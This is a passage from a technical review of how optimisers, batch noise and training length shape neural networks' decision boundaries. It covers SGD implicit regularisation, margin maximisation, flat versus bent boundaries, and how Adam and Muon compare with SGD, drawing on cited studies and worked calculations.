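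*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this term can change the weights without changing the function. In the paper's simplest case, a network computes abx and the target is x plus random noise, so every pair with ab = 1 fits equally well. The average squared length of a single example's gradient is about 36 at a = 3 and b = 1/3, but 8 at a = b = 1. SGD with a batch size of 1 quickly reached the curve ab = 1 and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

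The network computed the same function throughout that drift. Tests on the weights, such as rank or neuron clustering, can therefore show a large effect of batch size even when the decision boundary has not moved.

#### Faster shrinking of irrelevant weights

Noise can also remove a network's dependence on useless inputs. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, proved this for deep linear networks with squared loss. Here, an input is irrelevant if it is uncorrelated with both the target and the relevant inputs. On average, each step multiplies a first-layer weight on such an input by

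1 − ηav for gradient descent, and

1 − ηav − η²a²c²/(2B) for SGD.

Here v is the input's mean square, a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron, and c depends on how much the input varies between batches. The extra shrinking is proportional to η²/B per step, or η/B per unit of training time.

The extra term arises because the shrinking factor varies from batch to batch. Suppose gradient descent multiplies a weight by 0.9 at each step, leaving 0.81 of it after two steps. If SGD multiplies the weight by 0.95 on one batch and 0.85 on the next, 0.8075 of it is left. The argument relies on passing through the whole dataset without repeats, so that batches with low factors balance one with an unusually high factor.

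A difference this small matters mainly because gradient descent can stop too early. Once the later layers ignore a neuron, gradient descent no longer changes its first-layer weights. If the labels are noisy or the network cannot fit them exactly, SGD keeps moving after the loss has levelled off, and the irrelevant first-layer weights can continue to shrink. For a two-layer network in which each input has its own weights, the number of steps this takes is roughly proportional to B/η², so doubling the batch size B doubles it and halving the learning rate η quadruples it.

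The proof does not carry over fully to ReLU networks, where some irrelevant weights can grow because each neuron responds to only part of the data. A ReLU network can also use an input whose average correlation with the label is zero, such as the slab coordinates of Shah and colleagues. In experiments with ReLU networks, Beneventano and colleagues found that only some neurons lost their irrelevant weights.

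#### Noise during step-by-step learning

A deep linear network started from small weights learns the parts of its target one at a time. These parts, called modes, correspond to the singular values of the target matrix, and the network learns the largest first. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how noise affects each mode. For a two-layer network without label noise, the rate at which noise spreads a mode of current size w and final size s is

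8(η/B)(s − w)²w².

The noise along a mode is close to zero when the mode is tiny, highest when it is half learned, and zero when it is fully learned. A burst of noise along a mode is therefore a sign that the network is learning it.

Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. This is weak evidence that noise simplifies a network, since gradient descent also learned the simplest parts first, without the noise.

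#### A limited number of neuron directions

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks end up with finitely many neuron directions when trained on regression with weight decay and a vanishing amount of added noise. The result needs few assumptions about the data, but its limit on the number of directions is very loose. For 100 training points in a plane, the limit works out to more than 9,000 directions, and a network could have a highly intricate boundary with far fewer.

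### Small batches and the Muon optimiser

Batch noise has a clearer role in Muon, an optimiser that sets all non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1. With full batches, this rescaling removes the differences in gradient size that make gradient descent learn large modes first. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that small batches restore gradual learning from simple to complex.

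Suppose two modes have gaps of 2 and 0.5 left to grow. Without noise, Muon gives both the same update of 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to each gap before the rescaling, the smaller gap has the wrong sign almost half the time. The average updates become 0.38 and 0.10, close to the original ratio of 4 to 1. The larger mode therefore grows faster, although in a two-layer network the modes are less separated than under gradient descent.

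The theorem covers deep linear networks with simplified noise. The researchers also trained a language model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and measured the effective rank of its weight matrices, which indicates how many directions each matrix uses substantially. The table gives the sum of the effective ranks over all matrices.

| Batch size | Effective rank, fixed learning rate | Effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch size |
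|---|---|---|
| Base | 42,928 | 42,928 |
| Twice the base | 43,040 | 42,952 |
| Four times the base | 43,182 | 43,048 |

The increases are consistent but small, at 0.6% and 0.3%. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the largest batch also had a quarter as many updates, which could explain some of the difference. In an image model, the effective rank of one component, the matrix that determines which parts of an image attend to each other, rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes.

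For Muon, η/B is probably not the right measure of noise. The noise enters before the rescaling, so its effect on the average push depends on the batch size but not on the learning rate. That would fit the table's last column, where the rank rises even though η/B is constant.

### An older finding about width

In *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers of many widths and found that the noise scale that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to width. The optimum was the same whether they varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate or the learning rate at a fixed batch size.

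The noise scale here is the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, multiplied by the number of training examples and divided by the variance of the initial weights. Under standard initialisation, this variance is proportional to 1/width, so the noise scale grows with width even if η/B stays the same. In practice, the best η/B did not change as the network became wider.

The largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width. If the largest batch size a network can use at the best η/B is 128, a network four times as wide can use at most 32. Beyond some width, even a batch size of 1 is too large. These results come from networks trained at a constant learning rate, mostly without batch normalisation, and do not show whether the best noise scale made the decision boundaries more or less linear.

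### Separating batch size from learning rate and training time

Comparing batch sizes for the same number of epochs changes the number of updates as well as the noise. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), networks trained for 30 epochs on small photographs reached 77.3% test accuracy with a batch size of 32 and 80.3% with 128. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to noise that kept the smaller-batch network from converging in time. That network also received four times as many updates.

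A better design crosses two learning rates with two batch sizes and gives every run the same training time, measured as the learning rate times the number of updates. In this example, that product is always 1,000.

| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | η/B | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 16 | 0.00125 | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| B | 0.02 | 128 | 0.00016 | 50,000 | 6,400,000 |
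| C | 0.16 | 128 | 0.00125 | 6,250 | 800,000 |
| D | 0.16 | 16 | 0.01 | 6,250 | 100,000 |

1. Choose learning rates that are stable at both batch sizes. Use plain SGD without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation, or keep their settings the same in every run.
2. Start each seed from the same initial weights in all four runs. Park and colleagues used 20 seeds per setting.
3. Add a full-batch run at each learning rate.
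4. Save each network at chosen training losses, as in a learning-rate sweep, and also at the planned end and when its validation accuracy is highest. Continue any run that has not yet reached the chosen losses.
5. Continue C and D to 50,000 updates as well, to check whether the number of updates matters.
6. At every checkpoint, record test accuracy and test the boundary directly, using agreement with a linear classifier and line segments.

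A and B differ in noise but not in step size or number of updates. If their boundaries differ while those of A and C match, noise is the likely cause. If A and B match but A and C differ, the larger steps are the more likely cause, and the full-batch runs should show a similar difference. If the differences disappear when the networks have the same training loss, batch size mainly changed how far training had progressed.

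The comparison is worth repeating with a larger training set because the critical batch size grows with the number of examples. A batch size of 128 may be above the critical value for the smaller set but below it for the larger one.

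## How long to train, and what the margin does at the end

Longer training can bend a flat boundary if some training points are still on the wrong side. If the flat boundary already fits every training point, further training mostly enlarges the outputs and shifts the boundary a little. The weights keep growing because logistic loss never reaches zero, but their direction, which determines the boundary, settles.

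### A linear classifier keeps turning, but very slowly

For a linear classifier on data that a plane separates, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training ends and how fast it gets there. From any starting weights, and at any sufficiently small learning rate, gradient descent on logistic loss turns the classifier towards the plane with the largest margin. For almost every dataset, the weights after t steps are

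w(t) = ŵ ln t + a bounded remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ · x) ≥ 1 on every training point.

This happens because the slope of the loss falls exponentially with q. A point with q = 10 contributes about 1/150 as much to the gradient as a point with q = 5. As the outputs grow, the points closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, so w becomes a weighted sum of those points, like the max-margin solution.

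The remainder does not grow, but the max-margin term grows only as ln t, so the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. On the symmetric four-point dataset from the section on early alignment, a linear classifier that starts from zero first points along the label-weighted mean, about 20 degrees from the max-margin direction, and then turns towards the max-margin direction. The table shows its later progress, calculated directly.

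| Learning rate × steps | Training loss | Angle from max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8° |
| 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0° |
| 10¹² | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.5° |

Halving the angle takes roughly the square of the training time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the last row would need 10¹⁴ steps.

### Networks settle too, but not always at the best margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without constant terms have this property, and for two layers the power is 2. Let S be the sum of e^(−q) over the training points. The smoothed margin of a two-layer network is

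ln(1/S) / ‖θ‖²,

which differs from the normalised margin by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖² for n training points. Lyu and Li proved that, once S is below 1, the smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow. For a two-layer network, the length of the weight vector then grows like √(ln t) and the loss falls like 1/(t ln t).

One of their lemmas also limits how far the weights can still turn. It implies that if the weight vector of a two-layer network turns by an angle φ (in radians) while its length grows by a factor r, the logarithm of the smoothed margin must rise by at least 2φ²/ln r. For example, if the weights turn by 10 degrees while their length grows by 40%, the smoothed margin must rise by at least about 20%. The length grows slowly, and a 40% increase requires extending the training time from t to roughly t², so the weights can hardly turn once the margin has almost stopped rising.

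Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights converges, so the decision boundary settles. The boundary can still move for a while after the network has fitted the data. In their example, the prediction surface of a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons was visibly different after much longer training than when the network first classified every point correctly.

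The limit is a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the problem of minimising ‖θ‖² subject to q ≥ 1 on every training point. A KKT point is the constrained counterpart of a point with zero gradient. At such a point,

θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇f(x_1) + … + λ_n y_n ∇f(x_n),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, no λ_i is negative, and λ_i is zero unless x_i has the smallest margin. For a linear classifier, only the max-margin solution satisfies these conditions. For a network, many solutions can satisfy them, including some with poor margins.

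*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two training points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled positive, and a network of two ReLU neurons. Suppose that initially one neuron has a positive output weight and is active on both points, while the other is active on neither. The inactive neuron gets no gradient, so it never changes. The active neuron turns to point straight up, where it responds only weakly to either point, and the normalised margin approaches 0.125. By direct calculation, using one neuron for each point would give a margin of about 0.26. Standard random initialisation leads to the worse outcome with non-negligible probability, and moving the points closer to opposite directions can make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

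Vardi and colleagues also found that a two-layer ReLU network has at least a locally optimal margin if no training point gives any neuron an input of exactly zero at the end of training. A solution with a much larger margin can still exist elsewhere in parameter space.

#### The slow rate in a nonlinear network

In a network, the boundary could in principle reach its final position quickly even if the weights grow slowly, because the constant terms can shift it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that this does not happen in a minimal case. Their network has one input and two ReLU neurons,

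f(x) = φ(w₁x + b₁) − φ(w₂x + b₂),

and the training points are −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The best position is 0. The numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t. For almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly, the input margin therefore approaches its best value at the rate 1/ln t.

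Longer training can make the margin worse for a time. With w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and both constants at zero, the boundary starts at exactly 0. In a direct calculation with small steps, it drifts to 0.21 when the learning rate times the number of steps is about 30. It then returns slowly, to 0.15 when that product is 1,000 and 0.08 when it is 1,000,000.

Of 10,000 runs with a standard initialisation, 2,368 learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of those, the numerator ended with an absolute value of 1 or more. These runs would need a denominator of about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, and by direct calculation, reaching that denominator takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

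### When the best classifier is itself flat

A KKT point can have a nonlinear decision boundary, so the general theorems are not enough to explain why networks end up with linear ones. Lyu and colleagues showed why this happens for leaky ReLU networks on symmetric data, where every x is paired with a −x of the opposite label.

The first part of the argument shows that no bent network can have a larger normalised margin than the best linear one. Take any network f and define

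g(x) = [f(x) − f(−x)]/2.

Replacing each neuron (a, w) of f with two neurons, (a/√2, w/√2) and (−a/√2, −w/√2), gives a network g with the same ‖θ‖². If f has q of at least γ on both x and −x, then g does too, so g's normalised margin is at least as large as f's. For leaky ReLU, g is linear because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. Lyu and colleagues also proved that every network with the largest margin on such data computes a linear function, with the max-margin plane as its boundary.

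The second part shows that training reaches this classifier. Early in training, the neurons align into two groups that point in opposite directions, and the network then behaves like one with two neurons. Lyu and colleagues proved that the two-neuron network converges to the largest margin if its positive neuron starts on the correct side of the max-margin plane and its negative neuron starts on the other side. The wide network does the same if its starting weights are small enough and each group contains at least one neuron.

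On symmetric data, then, training for longer improves the margin without bending the boundary.

### Three points that make the flat boundary a poor one

Without symmetry, training can end at a plane even when a bent boundary would be much better. The construction of Lyu and colleagues starts from any linearly separable dataset. Let w* be the unit vector at right angles to its max-margin plane, pointing towards the positive class, and let v be a unit vector at right angles to w*. The construction adds three positive points:

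- Hw*, with H large;
- εw* + Kv, with ε small and K large;
- εw* − Kv.

For example, suppose the data start with a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative point at (−1, 0), and the network uses leaky ReLU with α = 0.5. Setting H = 40, K = 2 and ε = 0.1 adds positive points at (40, 0), (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2). By direct calculation, these values meet the theorem's conditions on the data.

The distant point lets the positive neurons dominate, so with probability 1 − 2^−m, training from small enough weights ends at a multiple of φ(x₁). The decision boundary is then the vertical axis, only 0.1 from the two nearest points.

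A network with two positive neurons along (1, 0.85) and (1, −0.85) computes φ(x₁ + 0.85x₂) + φ(x₁ − 0.85x₂), and its boundary is the bent line x₁ = −0.28|x₂|. By direct calculation, its input margin is 0.64, compared with 0.1 for the learned classifier, and its normalised margin is 0.19, compared with 0.05.

More training does not turn the flat solution into the bent one. To create the bend, some neurons would have to tilt upwards and others downwards until each stopped being active on one of the two nearby points, which takes a tilt of 2.9 degrees. For smaller tilts, the vertical parts cancel on every training point, and the network needs longer weights to produce the same outputs. The normalised margin would therefore have to fall before it could rise, but gradient flow does not lower the smoothed margin once the network has fitted the data.

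### Neurons that agree end up identical

Sarussi and colleagues found a condition, which they call the neural agreement regime, that guarantees a flat boundary whatever the initialisation. It applies to a leaky ReLU network with fixed output weights of equal size. Two neurons agree on a training point if the inner products of their weight vectors with that point have the same sign. The condition requires that, from some time onwards, all the positive neurons agree with one another on every training point, all the negative neurons agree with one another on every training point, and each normalised inner product stays at least some fixed distance from zero. If the average loss is already below 1/n, gradient flow then ends with all the positive neurons identical and all the negative neurons identical, so the boundary is flat.

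The neurons can still point in quite different directions when they first become active on the same points. They end up identical because, as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, neurons at a KKT point that have the same output sign and are active on the same points are the same weighted sum of training inputs.

In a special case, one can calculate the final boundary in advance. If every positive neuron classifies all the training points correctly and every negative neuron gets them all wrong, the two final directions w and u come from minimising ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² subject to

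w · x − αu · x ≥ 1 for every positive point, and

u · x − αw · x ≥ 1 for every negative point.

This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it. Sarussi and colleagues trained a 100-neuron network on two Gaussian clusters with a gap between them, and its boundary and neurons closely matched the solution. They also give an example in which training does not reach this special case.

Lyu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not explain why neurons come to agree, but it is useful as a check. One can compute the sign of w_k · x_i for every neuron and training point at several late checkpoints. If neurons with the same output sign always agree on the sign of this product, and no product is drifting towards zero, longer training is unlikely to bend the boundary. If they disagree on many points, the boundary may already be bent or still be changing.

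### Why training stalls at a plane

In the late phase, the function G from early alignment still determines how fast a neuron grows, but it is now computed from the current slopes of the loss. This rate is substantial while the network is fitting its data. After a plane has fitted every point, all the slopes shrink together, so the growth rate falls too.

A direct calculation shows how much this slows the growth of a new feature. In a two-layer network that has fitted its data, the main neurons grow like √(ln t), so G in their direction shrinks like 1/(2t ln t). Suppose that a small stray neuron points in a direction where G is R times as large. Between times t₁ and t₂, its size relative to the main neurons increases by a factor of

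(ln t₂ / ln t₁)^((R − 1)/2).

In the three-point example, R is about 5 for a neuron pointing almost straight up. Between times 10³ and 10⁶, such a neuron would grow only fourfold. If it began at a thousandth the size of the main neurons, it would still be only 1/250 of their size. With small enough starting weights, no such neurons would exist, because early alignment would already have turned them all.

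The outcome is different if a plane cannot fit the data. A point has a slope above 1/2 for as long as it is misclassified. If the misclassified points keep G at 0.025 in some new direction, a neuron in that direction grows exponentially and becomes 1,000 times larger in a training time of about 280, or 28,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The remaining errors can therefore make the network learn new directions in a practical amount of time, if they push some neuron consistently in one direction.

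### When training stops short of fitting the data

Errors do not always push neurons in a useful direction. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) studied regression with squared loss, where each target is a linear function of the input plus random noise. A wide ReLU network can fit every noisy target exactly, as long as no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, with enough training data, training never reaches such a fit, however wide the network is and however long it trains.

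The theorem applies to gradient flow from small weights when the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d for inputs of dimension d. It also assumes that the inputs have a symmetric distribution and stay away from the plane where the true function is zero. The network converges to the difference of two ReLU neurons that point in nearly opposite directions. One is the least-squares linear fit on the examples where the true function is positive, and the other is the fit on the rest. The two fits are nearly the same, so the network is almost linear.

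After early alignment, all the positive neurons are active on the same half of the data, so each receives a gradient proportional to the same sum of errors times inputs. The network stops at the least-squares fit because that is exactly where this sum is zero. Individual examples still have errors, but they cancel in every neuron's gradient. A neuron active on only a few of the examples could reduce these errors, but no such neuron is left.

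The noise also affects early alignment, but its contribution to the push on a neuron shrinks roughly like √(d log n / n) as the number of examples n grows. When n is small, the noise can create many directions in which neurons settle, and these neurons can later fit individual points. These extra directions disappear when n is large, leaving only those that come from the true function.

Boursier and Flammarion tested this with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and 10,000 neurons, without the theorem's restrictions on the inputs and starting weights. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network fitted the training set but had a much higher test loss than least squares. With more, its training loss stayed close to that of least squares and its test loss was close to the noise level. The share of neurons more than about 26 degrees from the line through the least-squares solution fell from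 69% with 500 examples to 9% with 5,000.

The same behaviour appeared with a smooth activation, with Adam and with a more complex true function. In the last case, the network came close to the predictor that does best on new data, rather than to a linear one. Networks trained with very small learning rates still did not fit the training data exactly, so the stability limit on curvature does not explain the result. The theorem covers only a linear true function and squared loss. Boursier and Flammarion note that networks often fit their training sets exactly in classification, so the threshold may be much higher for classification or may not exist.

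### Linear at first, or linear for good

These results help explain why the image networks studied by Nakkiran and colleagues start out behaving like linear classifiers and later become much more accurate, while the networks in Lyu and colleagues' theorems stay linear forever. The difference depends on what is left to learn once the network has found a good plane.

| Training data | Errors left by the plane | Likely effect of longer training |
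|---|---|---|
| A plane separates the classes, neurons aligned | None | Boundary stays flat and its margin slowly changes |
| True rule is nonlinear | Many, with a consistent pattern | Boundary bends towards the true rule |
| True rule is linear with noise, few examples | Scattered | Network fits individual points |
| True rule is linear with noise, many examples | Scattered, but they cancel | Network stays close to the linear rule |

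The last two rows are based on regression experiments, so they are less certain for classification. The second row also has exceptions. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with a blurred linear coordinate, for example, the networks memorised most of the training points that the best single cut got wrong but did not learn the bands.

Boursier and Flammarion's experiment suggests how this can happen. Even above the threshold, a few neurons had not aligned by the end of the early phase. They later grew and fitted a few training points, which lowered the training loss slightly but barely affected the test loss. A neuron that is active on one point and few others can memorise that point without finding the feature that would explain its label. In the data of Shah and colleagues, the push towards the bands is weak, so memorisation may well have been faster. Once a network has memorised the points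 that the plane got wrong, their gradients shrink too, which removes the errors that could have driven it to learn the bands.

A falling training loss is therefore not evidence that the network is learning the better rule if held-out accuracy stays the same.

### Deciding when to stop

If the average logistic loss is below (ln 2)/n, every training point must be on the correct side of the boundary. For 1,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.0007. Until the network has fitted the data, training is worth continuing as long as held-out accuracy is improving or the boundary is still changing. Afterwards, changes depend on the logarithm of training time, so doubling the number of epochs reveals very little, and checkpoints are better spaced by factors of ten.

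Raising the learning rate as the loss falls can speed up the late phase. Lyu and Li compared this with a constant rate of 0.01 on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 with the constant rate and about 0.0012 with the increasing rate, which also brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot in a nonlinear network or permanently switch off ReLU neurons. A faster late phase also doesn't restore directions that the network has already lost.

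Rising validation loss is not a good reason to stop training. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came by epoch 400, when the error was 9.1%. As the network's outputs grow, each example that is still misclassified adds more to the loss, so the loss can rise even when fewer examples are misclassified.

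## How to get a nonlinear boundary when one is wanted

Switching from SGD to Adam is the remedy with the most evidence. A theorem supports it for a simplified version of Adam, and experiments on synthetic data, images and text mostly support it too. But the switch made no difference on the slab data of Shah and colleagues, so it works only under some conditions.

### How Adam strengthens weak gradients

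For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε).

The stability constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has one of 0.001. Gradient descent moves the first weight 1,000 times as fast as the second. Under Adam, m/√v is 1 for both, so they move at the same speed.

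This works only if the weak gradient is steady. If it averages 0.001 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.1, √v is about 0.1, and the weight moves at about 1% of full speed on average. This may be why Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam's boundary on their Gaussian clusters was less bent with a batch size of 50 than with full batches, though still more bent than SGD's.

Without the averaging, m is the current gradient and √v is its absolute value, so every weight moves up or down by exactly η. This simplified method is called sign descent.

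### Sign descent on the three clusters

In the three-cluster problem, a positive neuron tilted at 44 degrees receives a push at 35 degrees, so the vertical part of the push is about 70% of the horizontal part. Gradient descent therefore turns the neuron towards the horizontal, and the next push is even flatter. Sign descent makes the two parts equal, so the push is at 45 degrees and the neuron stays tilted.

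Vasudeva and colleagues proved that sign descent from small weights sends the neurons in three directions. Positive neurons end up along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on which side of the horizontal axis they start on. Negative neurons end up along (−1, 0), because the vertical part of each step reverses the previous one. Like the matching theorem for gradient flow, this theorem uses the population gradient, the linear loss and fixed output weights. It also requires the ratio μ/σ to lie between two constants.

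One can work out the boundary from these directions. In a wide network, half the neurons are negative and a quarter point in each tilted direction, so the output is proportional to

φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂) − 2φ(−x₁).

This is zero where 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0 to the left of the vertical axis, which gives a V whose arms lean about 18 degrees from the vertical, compared with 27 degrees for the Bayes rule. For σ = 0.1, the V has a directly calculated error of about 0.07%, compared with 0.06% for the Bayes rule and 0.6% for the vertical axis. In the matching simulation, Adam was 0.55 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent, close to the calculated difference between the V and the vertical axis.

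Sign descent also bends the boundary more than gradient descent does when the clusters have no spread. By direct calculation, the arms then lean about 13 degrees, compared with 3 degrees.

The effect persists under more realistic conditions, but the gain in accuracy is small. The 0.32-point gap from the first section came from networks of 1,000 neurons, trained with logistic loss and compared at a similar training loss. Moving all three clusters a sixth closer together, without changing their spread, widened the gap to 0.6 points. In other variants, with 10 to 100 input dimensions, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 0.62 points.

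### Adam on images and text

The gains can be much larger when the simple feature stops matching the label. In the patched-digit experiment, one class was 0s with a red patch and the other was 1s and 2s with a green patch. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer networks until the loss reached 0.005, then tested them with the patch colours swapped.

| Optimiser | Accuracy with colours swapped | Agreement with a linear model |
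|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

These four figures imply that the linear model was right on about 70% or 71% of the images, because two classifiers' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. The Adam network therefore corrected about half of the linear model's mistakes and added almost no new ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the linear model after correcting for accuracy, is about 0.9 for the SGD network and 0.55 for the Adam network. The SGD network's boundary was nearly linear on these images, and the Adam network's was less linear.

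Results were more mixed on the stacked images, where a digit usually matched the label and a vehicle always did. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups formed by digit class and vehicle class. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are standard image networks with 18 and 34 layers.

| Digit matches label | Network | SGD | Adam | SGD, last layer retrained | Adam, last layer retrained |
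|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ResNet-18 | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| 95% | ResNet-34 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| 99% | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| 99% | ResNet-34 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so even the Adam networks mostly followed the digit when the two halves disagreed. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, Adam's advantage disappeared, but it returned when the researchers retrained the last layer. The earlier layers had learned more about the vehicles with Adam, but the last layer had made little use of that information.

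Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard benchmarks with misleading features. On the two photograph datasets, switching from SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 72.0% to 73.4% and from 67.6% to 68.2%, which is within the variation between runs. On the two text datasets, it rose from 54.4% to 67.2% and from 43.7% to 69.6%. Average accuracy on the second text dataset also rose by almost 11 points, so SGD may simply have trained the network poorly. They tried only one SGD learning rate on the text datasets.

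A synthetic test with 50 binary inputs gave clearer evidence about feature learning. One input matched the label 90% of the time, while a complicated rule on eight others always matched it. At similar training losses, SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy, about what a model could get from the single input alone, and Adam reached 97.9%. But with PyTorch's default initialisation, SGD reached 95.6% and Adam 97.3%, so the starting weights caused much of SGD's disadvantage.

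### Why Adam did not help on slab data

Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on two slab datasets, using SGD, Adam or RMSProp and one of four activation functions. In all 24 combinations, shuffling the simplest coordinate reduced AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, so the networks relied on that coordinate alone.

One possible reason is that the researchers rotated their data at random. Adam rescales each input coordinate separately, so its behaviour depends on how the features line up with the coordinates. For example, if the three-cluster data are turned by 45 degrees, the line of symmetry runs along (1, 1), a direction that sign descent can follow exactly. Direct calculation for σ = 0.1 shows that all the neurons then line up with it, and the boundary is flat. In the patched digits and stacked images, by contrast, the simple and complex features occupy different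 pixels.

Adam may also have too little signal to amplify in the slab data. It divides the gradient by its size, which does not help if the gradient is only noise. In the three-cluster problem, a tilted neuron gets a steady vertical push, but in the simplified slab data, the push towards the slab coordinate is weak at first and averages zero once the neurons have aligned with the linear coordinate.

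A third difference is that the simplest coordinate in each of these slab datasets is enough to classify every example correctly. Adam's advantage on the stacked images shrank as the digit became more reliable, which fits this explanation. But the coloured patch was also perfectly reliable during training, and Adam still learned a lot about the digits there, so perfect reliability can't be the whole reason. Training with Adam on slab data without the rotation would show how much the rotation matters.

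### Muon learns features together

Muon, which sets all non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1, goes further than Adam in removing the order in which SGD learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the difference for two-layer linear networks. Under gradient flow from small weights, learning a feature of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s, so a feature of strength 4 appears about four times sooner than one of strength 1. Under a simplified Muon without momentum, all features grow at the same speed. In the simplest case, two weights each grow at speed 1, so their product after time t is t² and reaches s at time √s. The feature of strength 1 is therefore fully learned in half the time needed for the feature of strength 4.

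Learning features together can help or harm, depending on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the class, then tested it on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and performed better on the test images. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and Muon performed better.

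The simplified Muon can also miss structure that different parts of a task share. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate four items from seven input formats into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and handled the other 35 combinations. With the simplified Muon, it memorised the 14 it was trained on. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. A two-layer transformer trained with the full Muon failed in a similar way.

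These experiments measure which features a network uses and how well it generalises, so they do not show that Muon makes a decision boundary more nonlinear. If the rule the network fails to learn depends on a weak feature, Muon is worth trying with large batches, because small batches partly restore the tendency to learn simple features first.

### Which margin Adam and Muon maximise

The optimiser also affects the solution a network approaches late in training. Gradient descent tends to increase the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam without the stability constant instead favours a large margin relative to the largest weight, called the max-norm margin, and that Muon favours a large margin relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix. As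 with gradient descent, the guarantee is only that training ends at a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin.

A linear classifier shows why maximizing the max-norm margin can lead a model to use weak features. With one positive training point at (1, 0.01), the largest Euclidean margin comes from weights in the ratio 100 to 1, so the second feature barely affects the output. The max-norm margin is largest when the weights are equal, because raising the smaller weight to match the larger one increases the output at that point without increasing the max norm.

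This does not explain why Adam bends the boundary on the three clusters. Vasudeva and colleagues note that if separable discs replace the clusters, the flat and bent classifiers are both KKT points for both kinds of margin. The difference between the optimisers must then come from the path each takes during training, including early alignment.

#### The learning-rate schedule

The theorem needs a learning rate that falls quickly (faster than 1/√t for a two-layer network) and an activation smoother than ReLU. It also assumes that the weights converge in direction and classify every training point correctly. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies slower schedules, where the learning rate is proportional to t^α and the network has L layers. If α is above 1/L − 1/2, which includes a constant rate for three or more layers, a proof using deep linear networks shows that Adam has no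 single margin that it maximises in every run. Each run instead favours a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on that run's history.

For a two-layer network, a constant learning rate is exactly the borderline case. Adam still favours the max-norm margin in this case if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero coordinates.

#### The stability constant

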